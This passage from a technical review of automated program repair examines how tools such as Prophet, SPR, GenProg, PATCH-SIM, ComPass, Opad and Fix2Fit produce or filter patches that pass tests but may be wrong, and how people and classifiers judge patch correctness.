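where $r$ is the statement's place in the ranking of suspicious statements, $\varphi$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which of 3,515 features the patch has, and $\theta$ holds the learned weight of each feature. Other things being equal, an edit to a statement 100 places further down the ranking scores about 13 percent as much. Patches gain if they check a value that a nearby call uses, or a pointer that nearby code follows. They lose if they change a variable that nearby code also changes.

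Another php defect shows why the order matters. Php programs call `isset` to check whether something exists, such as the thousandth character of a string. Php wrongly reported an error when the character did not exist. The correct patch adds a condition before the error report. A wrong patch returns early at the same point, before the function has stored its result. Both pass all 6,957 tests, because the test that originally failed doesn't check that result. Prophet tries the correct patch first because its weights heavily penalize a return placed before an assignment. Prophet only ranks such early returns lower, whereas the rules of Tan and colleagues forbid them.

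### SPR, Prophet and GenProg on the same 105 defects

These are the final published figures for the whole benchmark, including the 36 cases that Long and Rinard classify as deliberate changes to a program:

| | GenProg | SPR | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 41 | 42 |
| Defects where the first plausible patch was correct | 2\* | 11 | 15 |
| Defects with a correct patch within 12 hours | not measured | 16 | 18 |

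\*Counting a correct patch from any of ten runs.

SPR and Prophet correctly repaired far more defects than GenProg, mainly because GenProg cannot make most of their correct patches. Even so, Prophet's first plausible patch was wrong for 27 of 42 defects.

Prophet's ranking can also place a correct patch too low. GenProg correctly removed python's support for two-digit years, but Prophet did not, although its search space contains that patch. Few of the human fixes only remove code, so Prophet gives such patches low scores.

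Long and Rinard also measured the effect of order alone by testing the same candidates against the same tests in different orders. The first plausible patch was correct for seven defects in random order, 11 in SPR's order and 15 in Prophet's. They ran the random order only once, so seven is a rough figure. When they removed the features that describe how a patch uses variables and constants, Prophet's count fell from 15 to 10.

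### What the search spaces contain

For the 2016 study, Long and Rinard set aside the 36 deliberate changes and kept 69 defects. They varied the search space by changing how many of the top statements the tools could edit (100, 200, 300 or 2,000), whether the tools could use richer conditions (with `<`, `>` and comparisons between variables), and whether they could insert short expressions such as `a + b`. This gives 16 configurations, and 1,104 search spaces across the 69 defects.

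For 45 of the defects, none of the 16 spaces contained a correct patch. For at least 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one correct patch, and the most for any defect was four. Long and Rinard then ran both tools in every configuration on these 24 defects, which took 768 runs and more than 9,000 hours of computing.

The table shows what Prophet found in the standard space, which uses 200 statements and neither extension. A candidate with a blank condition counts once, however many conditions could fill it. The medians come from the per-defect results that Long and Rinard list in a longer version of the study.

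| | php | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 13 | 11 |
| Candidates per defect, mean | 48,900 | 101,200 |
| Plausible patches, total | 285 | 2,564 |
| Plausible patches per defect, mean | 22 | 233 |
| Plausible patches per defect, median | 4 | 50 |
| Correct patches, total | 18 | 7 |

Of the 2,849 plausible patches, 25 (0.9 percent) were correct. Long and Rinard conclude that wrong plausible patches are typically "orders of magnitude" more abundant than correct ones. This is true of the totals, but 1,703 of the plausible patches were for a single libtiff defect. The median across the 24 defects was 12 plausible patches per defect, and for five php defects the only plausible patch was the correct one.

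Long and Rinard attribute php's better results to its 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program has. The explanation is reasonable, but php is only one program and may differ in other ways. Its tests also did not always rule out incorrect patches. Three of its defects each had between 69 and 92 plausible patches, at most two of them correct.

### Why a richer space can yield fewer repairs

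A larger search space contains correct patches for more defects, but the tools often found fewer of them. These are the results for five of the 16 configurations:

| Statements | Extensions | Candidates per defect, mean | Correct patch in space | Prophet: correct first | Prophet: wrong first | Prophet: none in 12 hours | SPR: correct first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 33,500 | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
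| 200 | none | 72,900 | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| 200 | both | 81,000 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| 2,000 | none | 851,700 | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2,000 | both | 930,400 | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

The three Prophet outcomes count only defects with a correct patch in the space. Both tools did better with 200 statements than with 100. The largest space added correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet's correct repairs fell from 15 to 6.

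One reason is that Prophet, with over 900,000 candidates per defect, often reached the 12-hour limit before it found any plausible patch. Wrong plausible patches are especially slow to check because the tool has to run every test on them, while it can drop a candidate that fails a test at the first failure.

The other reason is that a wrong patch may pass the tests before the tool reaches the correct one. This blocked Prophet's correct patch for four defects in the standard space and 11 in the largest.

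A defect in the BASIC compiler fbc shows how richer conditions can keep Prophet from finding a correct patch. In the standard space, Prophet found 47 plausible patches, and the first was correct. With the richer conditions it found 118, none correct, even though the edit that needed the right condition was still 33rd in the search order. SPR tries only the 20 best-matching conditions for each blank, and if Prophet has a similar limit, the new conditions probably crowded out the right one.

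### How selection affects the chance of a correct patch

Suppose a search space contains one correct patch and 40 wrong ones that pass the tests. A tool that tries candidates in random order is equally likely to reach any of these 41 first, so the patch it accepts is correct with probability 1/41, or about 2.4 percent. If new tests remove 90 percent of the wrong patches, four remain, and the probability rises to 1/5.

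A good ranking can achieve the same without any new test. Suppose that, at each draw, the tool is ten times as likely to pick the correct patch as any particular wrong one. The correct patch then comes first with probability 10/(10 + 40), which is also 1/5. In general, if $w$ wrong patches pass the original tests, new tests remove a fraction $f$ of them, and the ranking favours the correct patch by a factor of $k$, then

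$$P(\text{accepted patch is correct})=\frac{k}{k+(1-f)\,w}$$

| | $k$ | Wrong patches left | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 40 | 2.4% |
| Random order, twice as many wrong patches | 1 | 80 | 1.2% |
| New tests | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Ranking | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| New tests and ranking | 10 | 4 | 71% |

If the search space contains no correct patch, a ranking can only choose among wrong patches, while better tests may lead the tool to reject them all, as happened with GenProg.

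Ranking also helps a developer who is willing to read several patches. Long and Rinard calculated the result of reading up to ten plausible patches for each of the 24 defects and stopping at the first correct one. In Prophet's order, the developer would read 84 patches and find a correct one for 16 defects. In random order, the developer would read about 126 and find a correct one for 12 or 13. Most of the gain comes from programs other than php, and those programs had weaker tests.

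Passing a test suite is also weaker evidence that a patch is correct when a tool tries many candidates. Suppose the tests reject 99.9 percent of wrong patches. If a developer writes one patch with an even chance of being correct, and it passes, the odds that it is correct are 1,000 to 1. If a tool runs the same tests on 72,900 candidates, one of which is correct, about 73 wrong patches will also pass. A plausible patch picked at random then has about a 1 in 74 chance of being correct.

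Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by the same 1,000 whether the patch comes from a developer or the tool. The developer's patch had much better odds before it was tested. Any other source of patches that are more likely to be correct, perhaps including a language model, would have the same advantage. A developer who made random changes until the tests passed would do no better than the tool.

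### Other edits, languages and tests

The counts describe single edits to C programs from one benchmark. Long and Rinard estimate that 34 of the 69 defects need changes to at least three statements, and the counts give no basis for estimating how many wrong patches would pass in a space of such larger edits. The counts are also incomplete, because the tools often ran out of time before testing every candidate. Long and Rinard judged the patches from their own tools, although each patch they called correct matched the developers' fix.

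The proportions could be quite different for a tool that uses other information about the program. ClearView, one of the two systems from 2009, observes normal runs, learns rules that hold in them, and creates patches that enforce a rule when an attack breaks it. Long and Rinard report that it eliminated nine of the ten Firefox vulnerabilities in its evaluation, usually with the first patch it tried and always within three attempts. A patch counted as successful if the attack failed and Firefox kept running, which is a weaker standard than correct behaviour on every input.

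## Telling correct patches from plausible ones: people, generated tests and classifiers

When Long and Rinard estimated how many patches a developer would have to read, they assumed that the developer would recognize a correct patch. Experiments suggest that people often fail to do so. Researchers have also tried to automate the judgement, either by running the patched program on new inputs or by training a classifier on patches that people have labelled.

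### Readable patches that are wrong

Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012), in *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, asked more than 150 people to read 50-line excerpts of patched C code and answer questions a maintainer would ask, such as which conditions lead to a given line. The 40 patches, some written by developers and some generated by repair tools, addressed 32 real defects. The generated patches were slightly harder to maintain than the human ones. When each generated patch came with automatically written comments describing it, participants were as accurate as with human patches and needed less effort.

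The study did not examine correctness. Fry and colleagues treated every patch that passed the available tests as functionally correct, including one that almost certainly was not. Php's `substr_compare` wrongly reported that "abc" and "abcde" were equal. Php's developers fixed this by deleting a check that cut the comparison short. GenProg instead changed a helper function that trims strings, which now contains this code:

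```c
len--;    /* Do set len = len - 1 */
if (mode & 2) {
    for (i = len - 1; i >= 0; i--) {
        break;
    }
}
```

Before the patch, the loop removed unwanted characters from the end of a string one at a time and stopped at the first one it should keep. After the patch, the loop stops immediately, and the code shortens the string by exactly one character whatever the string contains. A string that ends in three spaces keeps at least two of them. Fry and colleagues noticed that the loop no longer had any effect, but discussed it only as dead code that might confuse maintainers. They report that the patch passed all 8,471 php regression tests. It may have passed because the php test harness was faulty, as Qi and colleagues later found.

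Participants answered questions about this code 6.05 percent more accurately than questions about the original, and questions about the developers' fix 0.25 percent less accurately than questions about the original. The added comment correctly describes the new statement, which helps a reader follow the code but isn't evidence that the statement should be there.

In the 2013 paper that introduced PAR, Kim, Nam and colleagues asked 89 students and 164 developers how acceptable they found various patches. Participants preferred PAR's patches to GenProg's. Martin Monperrus objected in a 2014 critical review that acceptability differs from correctness, and that a repair tool may have to trade one goal against another. PAR builds its patches from ten templates taken from human fixes, so even its wrong patches are likely to look familiar. A reader who judges only the few changed lines can miss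 errors, because correctness depends on what the whole program does on every input.

### Debugging with a suggested patch

A developer who can run and edit the program may judge a patch better than someone who only reads it. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) had 95 people fix five real bugs, some with the help of patches from GenProg or PAR. The participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* that high-quality patches helped participants fix the bugs correctly, but that participants did worse with low-quality patches than with no patch. People rated the patches' quality, and their ratings combined correctness with maintainability.

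*Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) describes an experiment closer to the situation Long and Rinard had imagined. Two groups of developers repaired defects in C programs. One group received five generated patches that had passed validation, one of which was correct. That group produced no more correct fixes than the other and was no faster. Its members spent much of their time working out how the variables in the patches related to the original code. Both groups already knew which line was defective, so the patches could not help by pointing to it.

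In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) studied correct and incorrect suggestions separately. Forty students, with a median of six years' programming experience, each attempted four debugging tasks drawn from nine Defects4J bugs. For each task, a student had either the project's tests alone or the tests and one suggested change that passed them all. The suggestion was the developers' own fix, a correct patch from a repair tool, or an overfitting one from a repair tool. The students did not know which kind they had.

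When participants were given a correct patch, 93.3 percent repaired the bug, but when they were given an overfitting one, 67.5 percent submitted an overfitting patch. Compared with having only the tests, having a correct patch from a tool raised the odds of success by 14,000 percent, and having an overfitting one lowered them by 65 percent. Odds exaggerate large effects, but a 65 percent fall is still substantial, since it would reduce an even chance of success to about one in four.

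The high success rate with correct suggestions does not show that the students could judge patches, because people who accepted every suggestion would produce roughly these results. The students rated the overfitting suggestions lower in quality, but most still submitted an overfitting patch. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience helped, though all the participants were students, with a median of less than two years of Java experience.

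Whether suggestions help overall depends on how often the tool is right. The experiment set that rate in advance by using bugs that had both a correct and an overfitting patch. A developer using the tools from the 2015 audit would have seen mostly wrong suggestions. At Facebook, developers reviewing patches from a repair tool called SapFix judged 48 percent of them correct and still modified half of those.

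Le Goues and colleagues say in their retrospective that industrial developers they have talked to now seem more willing to receive slightly incorrect suggestions from language models and fix them. Developers can fix a suggestion only if they notice the error.

### How reliable the published labels are

Most counts of correct patches rely on a researcher's reading of the code, and that researcher often built the repair tool. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2019) examined how reliable such labels are, using independent judgements and newly generated tests on 189 patches from eight tools. The tests found a fault in only one of the 45 patches that the tools' developers had labelled correct. This is weak evidence that the other 44 labels were right, because the tests also missed more than 80 percent of the patches known to be overfitting.

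*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) describes a patch that three tools produced for the same bug in a Java charting library. Arja's developers labelled it correct, DeepRepair's labelled it overfitting, and jGenProg's labelled it unknown. The study's independent judges called it overfitting. Ye and colleagues then discussed the patch with the developers of DeepRepair and jGenProg, and they all agreed that it was correct. So even independent judges can mistakenly reject a correct patch.

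Ye and colleagues then checked labels on a larger scale, using 638 patches that 14 repair tools had produced for Defects4J bugs. The tools' developers had labelled 257 of them correct and 381 overfitting. For each bug, Ye and colleagues ran two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, on the library developers' fixed version. These generators call the program with many inputs and record its behaviour as the expected result. They produced almost 4.5 million tests in total. If a generated test failed on a tool's patch, the patch behaved differently from the library developers' fix, and Ye and colleagues classified it as overfitting.

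Of the 257 patches labelled correct, 160 were the same as the developers' fix apart from formatting, so no test could distinguish them. Of the other 97, whose labels required judgement, 16 failed at least one test. Ye and colleagues examined these 16 by hand and concluded that 10 were wrong, about one in ten of the 97. The researchers who had labelled them agreed in every case.

Two of the ten patches came from CapGen, which had inserted the right statement one or two lines too early. The program then ran out of memory on some inputs. Ye and colleagues think a person reading the code would be unlikely to notice this.

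Four more of the ten patches came from jGenProg and Nopol, and Martinez and colleagues had counted them as correct in their Defects4J study. This lowers that study's total from 11 correct patches out of 84 to seven. Martinez and Monperrus worked on both studies, so they were correcting their own labels.

The other six of the 16 patches were correct, and the tests had raised false alarms. One test set a required accuracy to a negative number, which is meaningless, but the generator had no way to rule it out. Another failed because two correct ways of calculating a logarithm differed in the last decimal places. One of the tool's patches was arguably better than the developers' fix, because it reported an illegal value that the fix silently ignored. Ye and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 2.3 percent, or 6 of 257. Leaving out the 160 identical patches, which could not have caused a false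 alarm, raises the rate to about 6 percent.

The tests also caught 274 of the 381 patches labelled overfitting, or 72 percent. EvoSuite alone caught 248. Ye and colleagues ran an earlier tool, DiffTGen, on the same patches, and it caught 143.

Qi Xin and Steven Reiss introduced DiffTGen in 2017. It generates inputs on which a patch changes the program's behaviour, and an oracle, usually a person, decides whether the new output is right. In this comparison, the developers' fix served as the oracle. DiffTGen compares only output values, so it misses patches that cause an unexpected exception or a memory failure.

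Both methods depended on a correct version of the program. Researchers have one when they grade repair tools on old bugs, but a developer with an unfixed bug does not.

### Two kinds of overfitting

Without a fixed version, a test generator can still run on the buggy program. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, explain why this helps with some wrong patches and not with others. They divide a program's inputs into those it handles wrongly before the patch and those it already handles correctly. A patch can then overfit in two ways:

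- **incomplete fixing**: the program still behaves wrongly on some of the inputs it handled wrongly before;
- **regression introduction**: the program now behaves wrongly on some of the inputs it used to handle correctly.

Their example is a function that should add one to a whole number `x` if it is from 1 to 7, and subtract one otherwise. The programmer wrote the condition as `x > 0 && x < 5`, so the function gives wrong answers for 5, 6 and 7.

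| Condition after the patch | Still wrong | Newly wrong | Kind of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x > 0 && x < 8` | – | – | none, the patch is correct |
| `x > 0 && x < 7` | 7 | – | incomplete fixing |
| `x > 0 && x < 10` | – | 8, 9 | regression introduction |
| `x > -1 && x < 7` | 7 | 0 | both |

In the earlier toy example, the bounds check with a limit of 30 characters is an incomplete fix, and deleting the copy fails in both ways.

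Suppose a generator runs the buggy function on 8. The function correctly returns 7, and the generator records a test that expects 7. This test rules out the third condition in the table. If the generator runs the function on 7, the function returns 6 when it should return 8. The generator cannot detect the error, so it records a test that expects 6, which a correct patch would fail.

Tests generated from the buggy program can protect behaviour that was already right, but their expected outputs are wrong for the inputs that need fixing. Better test generators would not solve this problem, because someone or something still has to provide the correct outputs.

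Yu and colleagues built UnsatGuided to use the good generated tests and drop some of the bad ones. It first runs a repair tool with the human-written tests to find a patch. It then adds the generated tests one at a time and runs the tool again after each. If the tool can no longer find a patch within twice the original time, UnsatGuided discards the new test because it probably contradicts the others.

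This works only if the human-written tests cover enough of the faulty inputs. Suppose they require the function to return 8 for the input 7. A generated test that expects 4 for the input 5 then causes a contradiction, because no single range of numbers includes 1 and 7 but leaves out 5, so UnsatGuided discards the test. If the highest faulty input in the human-written tests is instead 6, a generated test that expects the wrong answer for 7 causes no contradiction. UnsatGuided keeps that test, and the repair tool has to preserve part of the bug.

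Yu and colleagues tried UnsatGuided with Nopol on the 224 Defects4J bugs from the earlier studies. Nopol alone found plausible patches for 42 of them. Yu and colleagues used the developers' fixes to correct any wrong expected answers in the generated tests, then ran the tests on these patches.

| | Nopol's patches | Improved by UnsatGuided | Made worse | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fixing | 13 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
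| Regression introduction | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |

Six patches had both problems, so 26 of the 42 failed at least one test. The other 16 failed none, but Yu and colleagues read them and found only two correct.

"Improved" means that the new patch failed fewer tests on average, but it could still be wrong. Yu and colleagues examined one randomly chosen new patch for each bug where the result had changed, and only one wrong patch had become correct. An earlier version of the study, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), also covered jGenProg. In that version, they listed several plausible patches for a bug and chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests. The extra tests often changed which patch was chosen but again had little effect on whether it was correct.

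### PATCH-SIM: comparing execution traces

Xiong and colleagues tried to manage without right answers altogether. They assumed that a correct patch changes how the program runs on failing tests and leaves it much the same on passing ones. Their tool for Java, PATCH-SIM, compares execution traces, which are lists of the statements a program executes, in order. The distance between two traces $a$ and $b$ is

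$$d(a,b)=1-\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)|}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where LCS is the longest sequence of statements that appears in both traces in the same order, possibly with gaps. Identical traces have distance 0, and traces with no statement in common have distance 1. PATCH-SIM judges a patch in four steps:

1. It runs Randoop on the buggy program for three minutes and keeps up to 20 new inputs that reach the patched method.
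2. It compares the trace of each new input with those of the original tests, all on the buggy program. The input counts as passing if the nearest trace belongs to a passing test, and as failing if it belongs to a failing test. PATCH-SIM discards the input if there is a tie.
3. It runs every test before and after the patch and measures the distance between the two traces.
4. It rejects the patch if the largest distance for any passing test is at least 0.25, or at least as large as the average distance for the failing tests.

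One of the patches it rejected came from jKali and made a chart-drawing method return immediately. All the tests passed because they checked only that drawing caused no exception. But a passing test that had executed the whole method before the patch now skipped it, and this change in the test's execution trace led to the rejection.

The method can fail on the function that copies a comment into a 16-byte buffer. Suppose again that the function is the whole program, and that Randoop's counterpart for C generates a record with a five-character comment.

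| Comment in the record | Trace in the original program | Distance with the copy deleted | Distance with the bounds check |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | clear buffer, check for comment, return | 0 | 0 |
| 40 characters | clear buffer, check for comment, copy | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 characters | clear buffer, check for comment, copy, return | 1/4 | 1/5 |

The trace for the five-character comment is at distance 1/4 from both the passing tests and the failing one, so PATCH-SIM would discard it as a tie and accept both patches. If the comment counted as a passing test, PATCH-SIM would reject the deletion, because 1/4 reaches the limit, and accept the bounds check. None of the remaining passing tests reaches the copy, so their traces do not change when it is deleted. Qi and colleagues had often found the same situation in GenProg's benchmark.

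Xiong and colleagues tested PATCH-SIM on 139 plausible patches for Defects4J bugs, of which 110 were incorrect. It rejected 62 of the incorrect patches, or 56 percent, and none of the 29 correct ones. Comparing traces on the original tests alone rejected 54, so the generated inputs added only eight. Tan and colleagues' rules against deletions and early returns caught 27 of the 110 but also rejected one correct patch. PATCH-SIM had missed 14 of those 27, so the two methods together would have caught 76. A check for new crashes, modelled on a filter called Opad, caught three at most.

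After PATCH-SIM filtering, 77 patches remained, 48 of which were incorrect. For 21 of those 48, the failing test was the only original test that reached the patched method.

A tool that wrongly rejects almost 10 percent of correct patches could also reject none in a sample of 29. When Xiong and colleagues ran PATCH-SIM on 194 patches by the libraries' own developers, it rejected 16, or 8 percent. All 16 had considerably changed which statements the program runs or their order. In ten of them, the program behaved almost as before on the passing tests but ran different statements, for example by calling another method that does the same job. A repair tool that writes more elaborate patches than jKali or Nopol would probably have its correct patches rejected more often.

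### Learned classifiers

A classifier predicts from the code whether a patch is correct, so it needs no new tests. A recent example, *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), builds on BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers and was not originally trained on code.

Zhang and colleagues first rewrote about 485,000 pieces of code using 18 rules that preserve their behaviour, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. They trained BERT to give the original and rewritten versions similar numerical representations, so that it would respond less to superficial differences. They then trained it on labelled patches and rewritten copies of them to tell correct patches from overfitting ones.

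ComPass was evaluated on 2,274 plausible patches for Defects4J bugs, produced by more than 30 repair tools. Its accuracy was 88.35 percent, about six points higher than that of APPT, an earlier classifier also based on BERT. Its precision was 87.50 percent and its recall 88.69 percent. These figures imply that the data contained nearly equal numbers of correct and overfitting patches and that ComPass misjudged 11 to 12 percent of each, so it would reject about one correct patch in nine.

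Real repair tools may produce far fewer correct patches than that. The next table applies the error rates of PATCH-SIM and ComPass to two starting points. Its figures are valid only if the rates are the same for other tools and PATCH-SIM rejects no correct patches.

| Share of plausible patches that are correct | After PATCH-SIM | After ComPass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 6.6%, as in the 2015 audit | 14% | about 35% |

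With the audit's mix of patches, almost two thirds of those that ComPass accepted would still be wrong.

ComPass's error rates may also be worse on unfamiliar software. All 2,274 patches come from Defects4J, where different tools often patch the same bug. If some patches for a bug are in the training data and others are in the test data, a classifier can do well by recognizing the bug. On projects it had not seen in training, ComPass still did better than the other classifiers Zhang and colleagues tested. The labels are another source of error. Ye and colleagues had found that about a tenth of the less obvious "correct" labels were wrong, and a classifier trained on such labels may learn to repeat the mistakes.

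Zhang and colleagues propose using ComPass as a quick filter before more demanding validation or inspection by a person. This is safer than using it for final approval, though a developer may never see a correct patch that the filter discards.

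## Repair judged by crashes before language models

Most filters that run a patch on new inputs need someone to supply the right output for each input. A crash check does not, because an out-of-bounds write is an error whatever the program was supposed to print. A tool can therefore look for one on any input it can generate. Researchers were judging repairs this way long before language models wrote patches.

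### What a crash check accepts

Let $x_0$ be the crash reproducer and let $K$ be the set of behaviours that count as a crash, including any that trigger a sanitizer report. A crash check accepts a patch if

$$P'(x_0)\notin K$$

A correct patch must satisfy $P'(x)\in A(x)$ for every input $x$. Crashing is almost never acceptable behaviour, so nearly every correct patch passes the check. But the check does not examine the program's output on $x_0$ or its behaviour on any other input. It is a weak proxy for correctness, like the exit codes in libtiff's test scripts, and is weaker in one respect, because a program that exits with an error code also passes.

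Consider five patches for the toy function that copies a record's comment into a 16-byte buffer. The reproducer is a record with a 40-character comment.

1. The bounds check returns −1 if the comment has more than 15 characters.
2. The deletion removes the `strcpy` line.
3. The early return puts `return -1;` at the top of the function, which rejects every record.
4. The larger buffer gives the function 64 bytes to write into instead of 16.
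5. The blanket rejection returns −1 for every record that has a comment.

| Patch | Reproducer: no crash | No comment: accepts, empty buffer | Fuzzing: no crash at 100 characters | Five-character comment kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds check | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Deletion | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| Early return | pass | **fail** | pass | **fail** |
| Larger buffer | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
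| Blanket rejection | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |

All five patches pass the reproducer. Output tests on records without comments rule out only the early return. Fuzzing with longer comments rules out the larger buffer, which overflows again at 64 characters. The deletion and the blanket rejection never write outside the buffer, so no input makes them crash and fuzzing cannot rule them out. Even a proof that $P'(x)\notin K$ for every input would not show that they are correct.

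A test that a short comment comes back unchanged rules out both the deletion and the blanket rejection. A test that expects −1 for the 40-character comment would rule out the deletion but not the blanket rejection. Fuzzing is still needed, because the larger buffer passes the short-comment test.

### Systems built to survive errors

Some early systems tried to keep the program running rather than produce the correct output on the input that caused the crash. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, did this with a C compiler that adds checks to memory accesses. The compiled program discards invalid writes, makes up values for invalid reads, and continues. Rinard and colleagues report that the compiler made several widely used Linux servers invulnerable to known attacks on their memory errors.

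If this compiler built both the toy function and `strcpy`, the program would store the first 16 characters of the 40-character comment and discard the remaining 25 bytes, including the zero that marks the end of the string. It would accept a record that it should reject, and the record's comment would be damaged. It would still handle every comment of up to 15 characters correctly, because the added checks change the program's behavior only when an access is invalid.

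Such systems change what the program does only when an error is about to happen, so they can hardly break an input that the program already handled correctly. This is their main advantage over deleting code. In Yu and colleagues' terms, they risk incomplete fixing but rarely introduce regressions.

RCV applies the same idea to two narrower classes of error, dividing by zero and using a null pointer. Long, Sidiroglou-Douskos and Rinard (2014), in *Automatic runtime error repair and containment via recovery shepherding*, tested it on 18 errors from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They compared RCV with the official patches by reading the source code, and concluded that the two give identical or equivalent results on all inputs for 11 of the 18 errors.

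RCV needs no source code. According to Long and colleagues, it attaches to the running program when an error occurs, repairs the execution, and tracks which values the repair has affected. It keeps those effects inside the process and detaches once none remain. The narrow error classes probably account for much of its success. A null pointer often means that something is missing, and a developer's patch would often just skip the missing item. Ignoring the error and continuing does roughly the same thing. But RCV does not check in advance that continuing makes sense, and because it tracks only part of the data flow, a made-up value may still end up in a saved file.

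ClearView, which learns rules from normal runs and enforces them during an attack, had more information to work with. *Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes an exercise in which a Red Team, acting as attackers, tried ten exploits. For seven of them, ClearView generated patches that let the application survive the attack and process later inputs. The Red Team also tried to make ClearView apply a harmful patch, but ClearView evaluated its patches and discarded the ineffective and damaging ones. Long and Rinard count nine successes, probably because they include patches from later runs with different settings.

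The MIT auditors of 2015 also judged at least four of ClearView's nine patches correct, a far larger share than for GenProg, RSRepair or AE. Ten exploits against one browser are a small sample, and Martin Rinard, one of the auditors, had helped build ClearView. Still, there are good reasons to expect ClearView to do better. A rule learned from normal runs carries information about intended behaviour that a crash does not. The evaluation also checked normal use, and the patched browser successfully processed 57 benign web pages. A patch that stopped the browser from displaying pages would have blocked every exploit but failed this check.

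Learned rules depend on the runs they come from. If a system like ClearView monitored the toy function only on comments of up to 12 characters, it might learn 12 as the limit and enforce it on legitimate comments of 13 to 15.

### Fuzzing the patched program

A fuzzer can extend a crash check from one input to thousands. In *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017) built a patch filter called Opad that uses the fuzzer AFL. AFL randomly changes the inputs of the developers' tests and keeps the changed inputs that reach new parts of the program. Opad then runs the unpatched and patched programs on all the inputs and looks for crashes. It also runs both programs under Valgrind, which reports memory errors and counts the bytes a program never frees.

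Large programs have many bugs, and a correct patch for one bug leaves the others in place. If Opad had rejected every patch that failed on some input, it would have thrown out correct patches for 53 percent of the defects. It therefore rejects a patch only when the patched program does worse than the unpatched one on at least one input.

Under this rule, Opad can accept a patch that only partly fixes a bug. It would accept the 64-byte buffer in the toy example, even though the patched function still crashes on a 100-character comment, because the unpatched function crashes on that comment too.

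Yang and colleagues tested Opad on patches for 45 defects in GenProg's benchmark:

| Tool | Wrong patches | Rejected by Opad |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg and AE | 120 | 49 |
| Kali | 17 | 7 |
| SPR | 290 | 265 |
| **Total** | **427** | **321** |

Opad rejected 75 percent of the wrong patches, but 238 of the 321 rejections were SPR patches for a single libtiff defect. SPR produced so many because it kept searching each time Opad rejected a patch. Without that defect, Opad rejected 73 of 179 wrong patches, or 41 percent.

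Opad also rejected the correct patch for the same libtiff defect. The unpatched program stopped before it reached an outdated assertion elsewhere in the code, but the correct patch let it continue, and the assertion failed. Any wrong patch that let the program continue could have triggered the same assertion, so some of the 238 rejections may have had little to do with those patches' faults. Yang and colleagues reported the assertion to libtiff's developers, who fixed it.

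Crashes on fuzzed inputs exposed wrong patches for only four of the 45 defects, one in gzip and three in libtiff. In one of the libtiff cases, the patches had removed a check for integer overflow. A crash oracle works well for this kind of deletion because removing a safety check creates new ways for the program to crash, while removing an ordinary feature usually doesn't. For GenProg and AE, Valgrind was more useful on the developers' existing tests, where it exposed 27 wrong patches.

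Yang and colleagues also examined how much a better oracle might help. They looked for fuzzed inputs that showed a relevant difference between the buggy program and the correctly patched one, and found them for nine of the 45 defects. For these nine, knowing the right output might have exposed more wrong patches. They found no such input for the other 36, but a fuzzed input can still expose new faults that a wrong patch introduces, as Valgrind showed for several php defects.

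Yang and colleagues also used Opad to guide SPR's search. One libtiff function tried to recover from malformed images, but it also did this for some well-formed ones because it checked `nstrips > 1` instead of `nstrips > 2`. SPR had disabled the recovery by adding `&& 0` to the condition. The patched program then crashed on some malformed images that AFL generated, because it used a garbage value as an array index. Opad rejected 13 such patches, and SPR then found the correct one.

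With Opad, SPR reportedly repaired 12 defects correctly instead of 11. The detailed results show 12 only when Opad looks for crashes alone. When Opad also used Valgrind checks on fuzzed inputs, it rejected the correct patches for two php defects, and the total fell to 10.

Opad's approach also depends on the programming language. In Java, invalid memory accesses raise exceptions instead of corrupting memory, which may be why a similar filter that Xiong and colleagues tried caught almost nothing.

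### Fix2Fit: choosing inputs that separate patches

The fuzzer AFL looks for inputs that reach new code, but two patches may differ only in how they treat one value in code that AFL has already reached. *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair* (Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury, 2019) introduced Fix2Fit, which searches for inputs on which the candidate patches behave differently.

Fix2Fit changes assignments and conditions, and can add a new condition in front of a statement. It starts with all the patches that pass the existing tests and groups those whose changed expression takes the same values in every test. When a fuzzed input splits a group, Fix2Fit keeps the input and generates more variations of it. It discards a patch if the patched program crashes or triggers a sanitizer report. Fix2Fit recognizes the original defect by comparing the sequence of function calls at each crash. Unlike Opad, it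 would therefore reject the 64-byte buffer once it generated a long enough comment.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with an overflow in FFmpeg, a library for processing audio and video. The decoder should stop with an error if the space left in its buffer is less than `width+4` bytes, but it checked for `width+3`. With only the crashing input as a test, there were 1,807 plausible patches. Here are three:

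| Stop with an error if the remaining space is | Crashes on other inputs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| at least `width+3` | yes | still overflows when there is less space |
| less than `width+5` | no | also rejects images that fit exactly |
| less than `width+4` | no | correct |

Fuzzing removes the patch in the first row but cannot remove the one in the second, because rejecting a valid image is not a crash. Someone would have to specify that an image that exactly fills the buffer should decode normally for Fix2Fit to rule out the second patch.

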